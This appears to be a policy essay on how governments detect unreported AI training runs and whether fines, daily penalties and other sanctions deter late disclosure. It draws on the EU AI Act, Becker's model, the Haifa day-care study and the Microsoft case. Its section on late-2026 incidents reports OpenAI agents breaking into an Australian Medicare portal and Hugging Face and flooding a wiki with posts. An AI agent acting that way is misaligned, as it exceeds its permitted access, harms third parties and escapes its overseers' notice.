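A developer could also spread a run over many small sites. Rahman's simulations suggest that such a run could cross every existing threshold without the authorities noticing, though at a higher cost. This is an extrapolation, since the largest published run using the methods he models took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a fiftieth of the example run. In 2024, Belfield acknowledged that his proposals would be less compelling if distributed training advanced.

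Rahman proposes combining chip registries with whistleblower programmes, short-notice inspections and ordinary intelligence work. The registry is especially useful because spreading out a run wastes compute, so the developer needs more chips in total. He thinks the extra cost currently makes this unattractive to developers, and avoiding a one-page notice would be a weak reason to accept it.

Mixed use is a more ordinary and probably more serious problem. A company that runs 100,000 chips for its customers can move 20,000 of them to training for 35 days. It doesn't need a new building or more chips, and the site looks much the same from outside. The argument that large runs are hard to hide applies well to a newcomer that must buy or rent a cluster, but much less well to companies that already own large fleets, which are the most likely to train the largest models.

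Hiding a run for good is also different from reporting it late. *Certified Safe* discusses developers that want to escape regulation altogether, which have to keep a run secret for as long as they use the model. A developer that only wants to finish training before officials can interfere needs to keep it secret for five weeks.

### What governments learned late in 2026

No government has publicly described discovering a training run that a developer failed to report. The closest evidence comes from incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into other organisations' computers. In Australia, officials depended on the company to tell them.

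In June 2026 OpenAI was running an internal test in which an agent had to find information about public spending on medicines. The agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the Australian government released in November:

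| Date (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal (18 June in California) | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
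| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office hears of it | 92 |

OpenAI sent the email to an address the agency keeps for security tips from the public, which helps explain why nobody read it for a day and a half. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about both the delay and how OpenAI gave notice. OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

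At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him saying that the company's response "was not good enough" and that it had learnt to inform people even when its information was incomplete. A representative of Anthropic, a rival developer, told the same hearing that his company would have given notice within days. Anthropic had found no such breach of its own in Australia, so it had not had to do this there.

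Kwon also agreed that the break-in "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Albanese had already said an inquiry would examine why the country's security agencies missed it, Sowetan's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health dept website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports.

Australia was still considering whether to introduce a legal deadline for reporting AI incidents, so OpenAI didn't miss one. A deadline like California's, 15 days from discovery, would have expired by 27 August, two weeks before the email. But it would not have applied in the weeks before 12 August, because OpenAI found the break-in only when it reviewed billions of past agent runs, after other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face.

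A developer can't overlook its own training run in this way, so the more relevant delay is the 29 days or more in which OpenAI knew and said nothing. If a developer stayed silent for 29 days from the start of the example run, six days of the run would remain. The Australian authorities had evidence of the break-in on their own servers, but a training run leaves none on a government's computers.

The European Commission learned of some incidents late even though companies had a duty to report them. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon in November 2026 that the companies had sent the Commission incident reports, but that it lacked an overall picture and had sometimes learned of incidents from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that her staff therefore sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, including how many incidents there had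 been and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen also said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

Incidents reach the press partly because they affect outsiders. Hugging Face, for example, knew that somebody had attacked it. In September 2026 independent researchers published an account of OpenAI agents that had left roughly 17,000 posts on a disused German wiki. OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't publicly disclosed the episode. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). A training run that stays inside the company's data centre has no victims and leaves no public posts, so journalists and researchers are less likely to find it.

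### Checking declared compute

In November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent an open letter on AI safety to the European Council, which brings together the heads of the EU's national governments. Two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, joined them. They argue that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU should build the capacity to verify those claims, including claims about compute. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the letter.

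California faces a similar task. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies choose their safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen its means of evaluating models.

A compute check compares the computation a developer declares with how long its chips were in use. Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold, for a run on the example's 20,000 chips. At the assumed speed, that run should take 13 days. If the data centre's records show the chips at work for 35 days, the developer would have to explain what they were doing for the other 22 days.

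There could be an innocent explanation. The chips may have served customers, or run failed experiments, which the Commission's guidelines let developers leave out. The developer could also claim that the chips ran at 15% of their peak speed instead of 40%, though that would be very low for such an expensive machine. To judge these answers, officials would need the number of chips from a registry or sales records, the hours from the data centre's logs, and a colleague who knows what efficiency to expect.

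This check compares the figure a developer has declared with the records. If the developer has sent no notice, there is no figure to compare, and officials would have to ask every owner of a large cluster to account for its chips' time.

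## Fines, daily penalties and the gain from waiting

A developer that doubts anybody will notice a missing report may still send it on time if it fears a large enough fine. The standard way to work out how large the fine must be comes from the economist Gary Becker. His essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treats breaking the law as an ordinary economic choice. A person offends if he expects to gain more than he would by spending his time and money another way. The theory doesn't depend on the offender's character or upbringing, so it applies at least as easily to companies as to individuals.

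Becker writes the expected utility of an offence as:

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Y is the offender's income from the offence, f is the punishment converted into money, p is the probability of conviction, and U measures how much the offender values a given income. With probability p the offender ends up with Y minus f, and otherwise he keeps all of Y.

### When a fine outweighs the delay

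For a developer it is simplest to count everything in money. Let V be what the company gains by delaying its report, F the fine, and p the probability that it ends up paying. This p covers more than discovery of the run, because officials must also prove the breach, decide to fine the company and defend the decision in court. Compared with reporting on time, waiting is worth:

p × (V − F) + (1 − p) × V = V − pF

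The developer reports on time only if the expected fine, pF, is greater than V, the value of the delay. So p, the developer's estimate of its chance of paying the fine, must exceed V/F, the break-even probability. If the delay is worth $50 million and the fine is $500 million, the fine deters only a developer that sees more than a one in ten chance of paying it.

In this version only the product of p and F matters. A 40% chance of a $120 million fine and a 4% chance of a $1.2 billion fine both cost $48 million on average. Becker shows that this holds only if the offender is neutral about risk. An offender who dislikes risk responds more to a larger fine, and one who enjoys risk responds more to a higher chance of conviction. Becker reports that people with judicial experience generally thought the chance of conviction mattered more, and studies of serious crimes in the United States suggested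 the same. This is weak evidence about how a company with a legal department would respond. A large company is probably close to neutral about a fine it can pay from one year's revenue, although its managers may be more cautious if they expect to lose their jobs over it.

If deterrence depends only on the probability of punishment, p, multiplied by the fine, F, a government can save money by catching few offenders and fining them enormously, because inspectors cost money and raising the fine in a statute doesn't. Becker derives this result for risk-neutral offenders. But he also mentions that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment looks too harsh, so raising F can lower p. The same problem would arise if the Commission imposed a billion-euro fine for a late one-page form. The developer would appeal, and the court might well reduce the fine.

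### After the deadline has passed

Suppose the fine is a fixed amount and the developer has already missed the deadline. It faces an expected cost of pF, and waiting another day doesn't increase that cost, so the developer will wait if the extra day is worth anything to it.

Once a developer has missed the deadline, filing can leave it worse off than staying silent, because a late notice admits the violation. Suppose a silent developer has a 10% chance of paying a $200 million fine, an expected cost of $20 million. If it files on day 40, the chance of a fine rises towards 100% and the expected cost towards $200 million. Unless officials are lenient with companies that come forward, the fine gives a late developer a reason never to report.

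A daily penalty grows with the length of the delay. If a developer gains v for each day it waits and has probability p of having to pay a penalty of c per day, then over T days it gains vT and expects to pay pcT. Waiting is therefore unprofitable when pc exceeds v, however long the delay.

In practice v falls over time. Silence about the example run is worth most during its 35 days, when officials could still interfere with the training. If v were constant, the developer would either report on time or never report, but a falling v can lead it to report late. Suppose each silent day is worth $1 million during the run and $100,000 afterwards. If the expected penalty, pc, is $300,000 a day, the developer stays silent until the run ends and then reports. The government gets the report sooner than under a fixed fine, but too late to influence the run. To get it on time, the expected penalty would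 have to exceed $1 million a day.

A daily penalty can also discourage a late developer from filing, if filing makes it more likely that the developer will pay for the days already past. The rule that pc must exceed v does not account for this. At $250,000 a day, a developer that is 60 days late could owe $15 million when it files.

The effect of a daily penalty depends heavily on when it starts to run. A law can count from the missed deadline, so a regulator who finds out six months later charges for all six months. EU law usually counts from a date that officials set in a decision addressed to the company. Officials can't address a decision to a developer they have never heard of, so this kind of penalty is useless against a hidden run. It is better suited to a known company that refuses to answer a request for information. In that case p may be close to 1, and the penalty's effect then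 depends on whether the daily amount is higher than the daily gain from waiting.

### What the laws allow

The text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page lets the Commission fine a provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, and negligence is a low enough bar to cover a company that simply forgot. The same ceiling applies to four kinds of conduct:

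- infringing the Act's rules for such models, which include the duty to notify
- ignoring a request for documents or information, or answering it wrongly or incompletely
- failing to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested
- refusing access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate

The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement when it sets the fine. A developer that is six months late can therefore expect a larger fine than one that is a week late, which puts the Article 101 fine between a fixed fine and a daily penalty. But the Act doesn't say how much each day of delay adds to the fine, so a developer can't calculate whether waiting another week is worth it. The 3% ceiling also applies however long the delay lasts.

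Article 101 also mentions a "periodic penalty payment", the EU's term for a daily penalty, in the sentence about setting the amount, but nothing in the article gives the European Commission the power to impose one. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which sets out the procedure for these fines, mentions such payments too, but only in its rules on time limits. The words look like leftovers from other EU laws. The Commission could argue that they imply a power to impose daily penalties, but courts are unlikely to accept a penalty that no provision clearly creates.

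The Digital Omnibus, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, created daily penalties in July 2026 for AI systems but not for models. Under the new Article 75c, the AI Office may charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply with, among other things, a formal decision ordering it to supply information. (Read literally, the wording could also mean 5% of annual turnover per day, but the penalties would then equal a full year's turnover after 20 days.) The power covers systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions for certain products and uses.

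Oddly, the AI Office can impose a daily penalty if a company won't answer questions about its chatbot, but apparently not if the company never sent the notice about the model behind the chatbot. Officials might learn something about a model by asking about a system that runs on it, but no such system exists yet during the example run.

A fine under Article 101 also takes time. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The Commission may extend this period if the company gives good reasons. The company can also ask to see the Commission's file. The minimum reply period alone is 60% as long as the example run, so a fine can't make up for an early notice that is already late and can only influence developers that consider it beforehand.

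A developer can't easily avoid a fine by waiting for the time limit to run out. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and if a breach is continuing, the five years begin only when it ends. Failing to file a notice plausibly counts as a continuing breach until the notice is filed. Each step in the investigation, such as a request for documents, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten, plus any time the case spends in court.

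The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under the Act on 29 August 2026, Mondaq reports. It sent one set to developers of advanced models, about safety and security, and another to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Each request must include a deadline, but a company that ignores the request faces only the Article 101 fine, with no daily penalty after the deadline.

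The American amounts are far smaller. California's SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about its compliance or fails to report an incident, according to The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The state's Attorney General has to sue for the penalty. When Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, her office announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

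The Defense Production Act, which the Commerce Department relied on for its 2024 survey of AI developers, has the smallest fine of all. Anyone who wilfully refuses to supply information under it risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is negligible to a company spending tens of millions of dollars on a training run. The prison term is a more serious threat, because the executive who signed the refusal would have to serve it. A bill in Congress from Senators Schatz and Warner would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*).

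### A 90-day delay

These maximums are easier to judge against an example, such as a hypothetical developer with $40 billion in annual revenue that would gain $50 million by reporting 90 days late.

The $50 million is an assumption, but a plausible one. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, which is also an assumption, the example run's 20,000 chips cost $960,000 a day. If an early notice led to questions that kept the chips idle for 52 days, the developer would lose about $50 million, which is less than half a day of its revenue.

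The table applies each maximum penalty to this delay. It compares only the amounts, because neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to report that a run has begun, and Article 75c doesn't cover models.

| Law or bill | Maximum | Total for a 90-day delay | Deters if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of annual turnover, or €15 million if higher | $1.2 billion | 4.2% |
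| EU AI Act, Article 75c (AI systems) | 5% of average daily turnover per day | $493 million | 10.1% |
| Schatz–Warner bill | $250,000 per violation per day | $22.5 million | Cannot deter |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million for a first violation | Cannot deter |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | Cannot deter |
| Defense Production Act | $10,000, a year in prison, or both | $10,000 | Cannot deter by money alone |

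A daily penalty doesn't deter delay if it is smaller than the developer's daily gain from waiting. The bill's penalty is $250,000 a day, while the developer gains about $556,000 a day by waiting. Even if the developer were certain to pay the penalty, it would come out $27.5 million ahead.

A prosecutor in California might argue that each day of delay is a separate violation. If a court agreed, the maximum penalty would rise to $90 million and the break-even probability would be 56%. A company would have good grounds to object, since one missing document looks much more like one violation than ninety.

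The 4.2% for Article 101 is too low, because it assumes that the Commission would impose the full fine of 3% of turnover. The Act requires fines to be proportionate as well as dissuasive, and the Commission must take account of the developer's commitments, for instance under a code of practice. The Commission would probably keep the largest fines for violations more serious than a late notice. A fine of 0.3% of turnover, or $120 million, would deter the delay only if the developer saw at least a 42% chance of paying it. At 0.1%, or $40 million, the developer would gain from the delay even if the fine were certain.

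The value of the delay is just as uncertain as the fine:

| Value of the delay | Fine of $1.2 billion (3%) | Fine of $120 million (0.3%) | Fine of $40 million (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.8% | 8.3% | 25% |
| $50 million | 4.2% | 42% | Cannot deter |
| $500 million | 42% | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |

If a developer expects early notice to lead only to a few awkward phone calls, even a small fine that it has a modest chance of having to pay is enough to make it give notice on time. If it expects notice to delay a major product by a month, avoiding that delay might be worth hundreds of millions, and only a fine near the maximum would have much effect. Officials don't know which the developer expects, and the developer has no reason to tell them.

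The year used to calculate the ceiling matters when a company is growing quickly. If the developer's revenue was only $20 billion in the preceding financial year, the 3% ceiling is $600 million and the break-even probability doubles to 8.3%. A fine also costs the developer less if it is paid later. At 10% interest, a $1.2 billion fine paid three years from now is worth about $900 million today.

Fines based on a percentage of turnover work well against established companies but badly against a newcomer funded by investors. Article 101 caps the fine at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the ceiling is €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million. A well-funded new laboratory may spend far more than that on a single training run while selling almost nothing. If delaying disclosure were worth $50 million to the laboratory, Article 101 couldn't deter it even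 if enforcement were certain.

### When a small fine makes things worse

In Becker's model, a small fine may have no effect, but it cannot do harm. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, found a case where one did. They studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, between January and June 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late, a teacher had to stay with the children. The contract did not specify what would happen to late parents.

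For four weeks the researchers counted late arrivals. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child whose parents were at least ten minutes late. The centres added the fines to the monthly bill, which was 1,400 shekels per child. The other four centres did not introduce a fine. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres withdrew the fine without explanation, and the researchers counted late arrivals for another four weeks.

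| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, with the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals roughly doubled under the fine and stayed high after it was removed. The increase wasn't immediate. Late arrivals averaged 12.3 in the first four weeks of the fine, when parents seem to have been testing how the centres would react. The comparison centres had no significant trend. Parents knew the staff would notice their lateness, so a low chance of detection can't explain the result.

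Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. One is that parents learned from the fine how the centre would respond to lateness. Before it, they may have worried that the centre would do something drastic if they were late too often, such as exclude their child. Once the centre introduced a 10-shekel fine, they concluded that this was the worst it would do. When the fine ended, parents still believed that the centre was lenient, which explains why lateness didn't fall.

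The other explanation is that parents had seen the teacher as a kind person whose patience they shouldn't abuse, and the fine made them see her as providing a service at a price. The price was also low compared with the 15 to 20 shekels an hour that a babysitter charged. This explanation fits the last four weeks less well, because the teacher was again staying late without charge. Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another rule, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", to make it fit. They conclude that they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

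The experiment was small, but *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated it in ten centres over 18 weeks, again with a 10-shekel fine in six of them. Lateness rose again under the fine, and this time it rose further after the fine ended. The increase was greatest among families that were often late before the fine.

The guilt explanation is a poor basis for concluding that a $1 million penalty will make AI developers report later than no penalty at all. A late parent sees the tired teacher at the door, whereas a company's lawyers have probably never met the official who is waiting for the form. Companies also routinely weigh costs against benefits, so a fine is less likely to introduce that way of thinking. The engineers and compliance staff who prepare the notice may still feel some guilt about filing late, and a manager who can cite the fine for lateness may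 find it easier to overrule them.

The information explanation applies to companies much better, because it doesn't depend on feelings. A developer that faces a new legal duty with no stated penalty has to guess how the government will respond to a violation. It might fear an investigation, a public dispute or the loss of government contracts. If the statute then sets a maximum penalty of $1 million, the company may decide that the government regards the matter as minor, and budget for the fine.

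Even so, a developer that misses a deadline can infer less from a small fine about the worst that could happen than the Haifa parents could, since they saw only the fine. A finding that a company broke the law can bring other consequences, including restrictions on its model under the AI Act, and a statute with a low maximum fine may still allow those.

The experiment also doesn't count against large fines. Gneezy and Rustichini say that a large enough fine would eventually reduce lateness. They mention American day-care centres that charge a high fee in proportion to the delay and seem to have few late parents, though they had not studied this systematically. The Haifa fine was small, at 0.7% of the monthly bill, and was the same whether a parent was ten minutes late or forty. The AI Act allows large fines, up to 3%, but if the first were as small as 0.01%, other developers would expect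 small fines too.

The EU has accidentally created conditions similar to those of the Haifa experiment. Developers had a duty to notify the Commission from August 2025 but faced no fines until August 2026. Comparing how promptly they sent their notices in the two periods would be a better guide than the Haifa results. The comparison would need a lot of caution, because only a handful of companies are involved and much else changed in those years.

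### Microsoft and the daily penalty

The EU used daily penalties to force Microsoft to disclose information in a competition case that ran from 2004 to 2012. Most office computers ran Microsoft's Windows software. Rival firms made servers, the shared machines that handle files and printing for a group of users, but these servers could not work properly with Windows without technical details that Microsoft withheld.

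On 24 March 2004 the European Commission found that Microsoft had abused its dominant position and fined it €497 million. The Commission also ordered the company to disclose complete and accurate interface documentation so that rival servers could work fully with Windows computers, according to a Commission press release reprinted in ECER's *12 juli* (2006). The fine punished past conduct, but the disclosure order required future action, which Microsoft could delay.

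The Commission eventually gave Microsoft until 15 December 2005 to comply, with a possible penalty of up to €2 million for each day after that. On 12 July 2006 it decided that the documentation was still inadequate and imposed a penalty of €280.5 million. Reuters' *European Commission fines Microsoft 281 million euros for non-compliance* reports that this covered 187 days, from 16 December to 20 June, at €1.5 million a day. The EU had never before in its 49 years penalised a company in this way for disobeying an antitrust decision, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *European Commission Fines Microsoft €280.5 Million in Antitrust Case* (2006).

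Neelie Kroes, the commissioner in charge, said that she had shown restraint and had sought to do only what was necessary to make Microsoft comply. She also announced that the rate would rise to €3 million a day from 31 July if the company still had not done so, The Irish Times' *EU fines Microsoft €280m* reports. The Commission was using for the first time a rule that permits daily penalties of up to 5% of sales, Pinsent Masons notes. Microsoft's revenue was then about $40 billion a year, the same as in the worked case above, so 5% of a day's sales was around $5.5 million. The Commission charged roughly a third of that. At the same rate, a daily penalty would deter the 90-day delay only if the developer thought it had at least a 29% chance of having to pay.

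On 27 February 2008 the Commission imposed a further penalty of €899 million on Microsoft because the company had charged unreasonable prices for access to the documentation until 22 October 2007, according to EUbusiness (2008). Kroes said that charging so much had made the offer of information pointless, Pinsent Masons reports. CMS's *European Commission fines Microsoft 889million* (the 889 is a slip for 899) gives the period covered as 21 June 2006 to 21 October 2007, which is 488 days at an average of about €1.8 million a day. In June 2012 the EU's General Court reduced the penalty to €860 million.

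| Date | Event | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March 2004 | The Commission orders disclosure and fines Microsoft €497 million | 0 |
| 16 December 2005 | Daily penalties begin to run | 632 |
| 12 July 2006 | The Commission imposes €280.5 million | 840 |
| September 2007 | The Court of First Instance upholds the 2004 decision | About 1,270 |
| 22 October 2007 | The period of unreasonable prices ends | 1,307 |
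| 27 February 2008 | The Commission imposes €899 million | 1,435 |
| June 2012 | The General Court reduces the €899 million to €860 million | About 3,000 |

Microsoft's rivals waited more than three and a half years for complete documentation at a reasonable price. Daily penalties accumulated for the last 22 months of that wait. Either the threat was too weak or Microsoft didn't believe it.

The reason may be that Microsoft was challenging the 2004 decision in court. Until September 2007 it could hope that the court would strike the decision down, and the penalties for disobeying it would then almost certainly have been cancelled too. In the formula, p was therefore well below 1, even though Microsoft knew that the Commission was watching. The pricing problem ended the month after the court ruled against Microsoft, which also announced that it would not appeal. The ruling may have influenced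 Microsoft as much as the penalties did, but the two effects can't be separated, because the penalties would have been much less frightening if the court had ruled the other way.

How quickly a daily penalty works also depends on what must be disclosed. Microsoft could hand over documents and argue for months about whether they were complete, and then about the price. A developer has far less to argue about in a compute estimate with two significant figures, so a daily penalty should work faster on a missing notice than it did on Microsoft. A full report on safety tests and training methods is closer to the Windows documentation, because a developer could send 300 pages on the due date and leave officials to work out what was missing.

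The Commission could not act quickly against Microsoft. The daily penalty started 632 days after the order, enough time to complete the example run 18 times.

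## Sanctions other than fines

If a developer gains more by delaying disclosure than it expects to lose in fines, a government needs other leverage. It might close a market to the company, cancel its contracts, stop its training run or prosecute its managers. Several of these measures would cost the company far more than a fine, but present law lets governments use few of them against a company whose only offence is a missing report.

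| Sanction | Who can use it | How fast it works | Cost to the developer | Cost to others | Available today for a missing report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model | European Commission | Weeks, once the model is on the market | European sales of the model | European users lose the model | Arguably, while the notice is outstanding |
| Export licence for a model | US Department of Commerce | Hours | Foreign sales, and possibly all sales | Users at home and abroad | Only on national-security grounds |
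| Refusing permission to train | Nobody yet | Before training | Idle chips and a later launch | Slower development if officials are slow | No |
| Cutting off chips, cloud services or power | Suppliers; governments through export controls | Hours for cloud and power, months for chips | A stopped run, or a smaller next one | Other customers of the same site | No, for a domestic developer |
| Exclusion from government contracts | Governments as customers | Days to announce, months to complete | Lost contracts and nervous customers | Agencies and contractors must switch | Not renewing a contract, yes; blacklisting, doubtful |
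| Prosecuting executives | Prosecutors | Years | Prison for individuals | Little | Only for lying or defying a formal demand |
| Securities law | Securities regulator and shareholders | Days for the share price, years for a lawsuit | Damages and a lower share price | Shareholders | Only if the company misled investors |
| Public naming | Any regulator or politician | A day | Reputation | Little | Usually |

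### Taking a model off the European market

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request that a developer restrict the availability of a model, withdraw it or recall it. The Act defines withdrawal of an AI system as stopping further supply, and recall as getting the system back from customers who already have it or disabling it. According to etailment, the Commission says it could take such steps in extreme cases. The Commission was speaking about models that had broken out of their test environments, which is much more serious than failing to submit a form.

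A restriction could easily cost more than a fine. If the developer with $40 billion in annual revenue earns 20% of it in the EU, and half of that from the restricted model, each day of restriction would cost it about $11 million in sales. Five days of lost sales would exceed the $50 million it gained by reporting late.

It is unclear whether the Commission could restrict a model because of a missing notice. Article 93 allows measures "where necessary and appropriate". It expressly mentions measures to make a developer comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and representatives in the EU, but not with Article 52, which covers the duty to notify. The Commission could argue that the power to restrict a model is listed separately and has no such limit. The developer would reply that a late notice doesn't make a model more dangerous.

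While the notice is outstanding, the Commission can argue that it needs the information to supervise the model. Once the developer has sent the notice, it has the better argument against a restriction, which would achieve nothing more. Article 93 might therefore help the Commission obtain an overdue notice, but it would be hard to use to punish lateness.

The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. The company then normally has at least ten working days to comment before the Commission acts, although officials can skip this step in urgent cases. A developer that ignores the Commission's request risks the same Article 101 fine, so enforcing the restriction still depends partly on fines.

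Timing is a bigger problem, because there is no model on the market to restrict during the example run's 35 days. The Commission can threaten to delay the launch, but that would worry a developer that plans to sell the model in Europe straight after training much more than one that intends to keep it in-house for a year.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced a leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, offline worldwide within a day. Anthropic had released it on 9 June. According to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, Fable had extra safeguards but shared an underlying model with Mythos 5, which was reserved for vetted users. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, the company received an order to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the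 US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, which required a BIS licence before any foreign national could use the models. Anthropic officials went to Washington to negotiate. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day, though only vetted American organisations would get Mythos 5.

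The dispute wasn't about disclosure. Anthropic understood that the government had heard of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, but the letter gave no details. The company had reviewed a demonstration and thought it revealed only minor, already known software flaws.

No federal law requires notice of a training run, so the Commerce Department couldn't use an export licence to punish a developer for failing to give it. The department could still require a licence for national-security reasons, and the June letter suggests that it need not explain them fully at the start. A developer that refused to tell the government about a powerful new model might reasonably fear a similar letter. Using licence requirements to enforce a reporting duty would be risky, because a court could ask whether the security concern was genuine.

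The suspension also affected people who had no part in the dispute. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that it had hit customers in the United States and Britain, and linked it to technological sovereignty, am.ee reports. But Fable had been available for only three days, and customers could switch to older Claude models. Removing a model that companies had built into their products over a year would do much more damage, so blocking a model at launch is least harmful for everyone except the developer.

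### Permission, chips and power

A permit system would penalize a developer that applies late by delaying its training run. *Certified Safe* proposes requiring a company to get a "Training Authorization" before it trains a model above a compute threshold. The company would have to give the regulator a timeline, estimates of the model's capabilities and proof of its security measures.

The regulator's own delays can also be expensive. *Certified Safe* says that a 1938 law gave the US Food and Drug Administration 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and that Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. If the example run's 20,000 chips sat idle for 60 days while officials considered an application, the developer would lose about $58 million at the rental price assumed earlier. The EU and the United States don't require developers to get permission to train, so they can't withhold permission as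 a sanction.

Belfield would halt runs whose developers skipped the notice, and adds that governments might also sanction the laboratory and the data centre, depending on how culpable they are. Halting a run has a major advantage over withdrawing a finished model, because no customers depend on the model yet. The developer can also resume from its latest saved copy, losing little except time. Idle chips would cost the developer $960,000 a day and its product would be delayed, so it would have a strong reason to send the notice quickly. But officials would need to find the run while it was under way, and they would need a new law to let them stop it.

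Belfield would also make access to advanced chips conditional on compliance. This would have little effect on the example run, whose developer already has its 20,000 chips, but it would put the next run at risk. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, so a company that couldn't buy more chips would soon fall behind its rivals. The penalty would therefore be large but slow to take effect, and it would be greatest for a company that is still expanding.

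A cloud provider could lock a customer out within hours, but the AI Act gives no one the power to order this when a developer fails to file a notice, and US federal law doesn't require a notice at all. A lockout order also wouldn't work against a developer that owns its data centre. Officials could in theory have the electricity cut off instead, but that would also cut off everyone else who uses the building.

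### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

Governments are also customers of AI developers, so they can decline to renew a contract or make notice of training runs a condition of the next one. Excluding a company from bidding altogether is harder. EU procurement law lets public buyers exclude a bidder for grave professional misconduct, but one late notice would probably not qualify.

The closest test of a hard deadline for an AI developer comes from the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, though that deadline concerned terms of use rather than disclosure. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic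 dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to accept the department's terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Otherwise, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

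| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the demand |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth sets the deadline | 0 |
| 26 February | Anthropic publicly refuses | 2 |
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth bans military contractors from any business with it | 3 |
| 4 March | Anthropic receives formal notice that it is a supply-chain risk | 8 |
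| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and Washington | 13 |
| 26 March | The California court suspends the measures before it | 30 |
| 8 April | The Washington appeals court refuses to suspend a parallel designation | 43 |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic | 184 |
| 25 September | The Washington appeals court rules for the department | 213 |

When Anthropic did not give in, the department cancelled its contracts with the company, began removing Claude from its systems and stopped other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Hegseth never carried out the threat to use the Defense Production Act.

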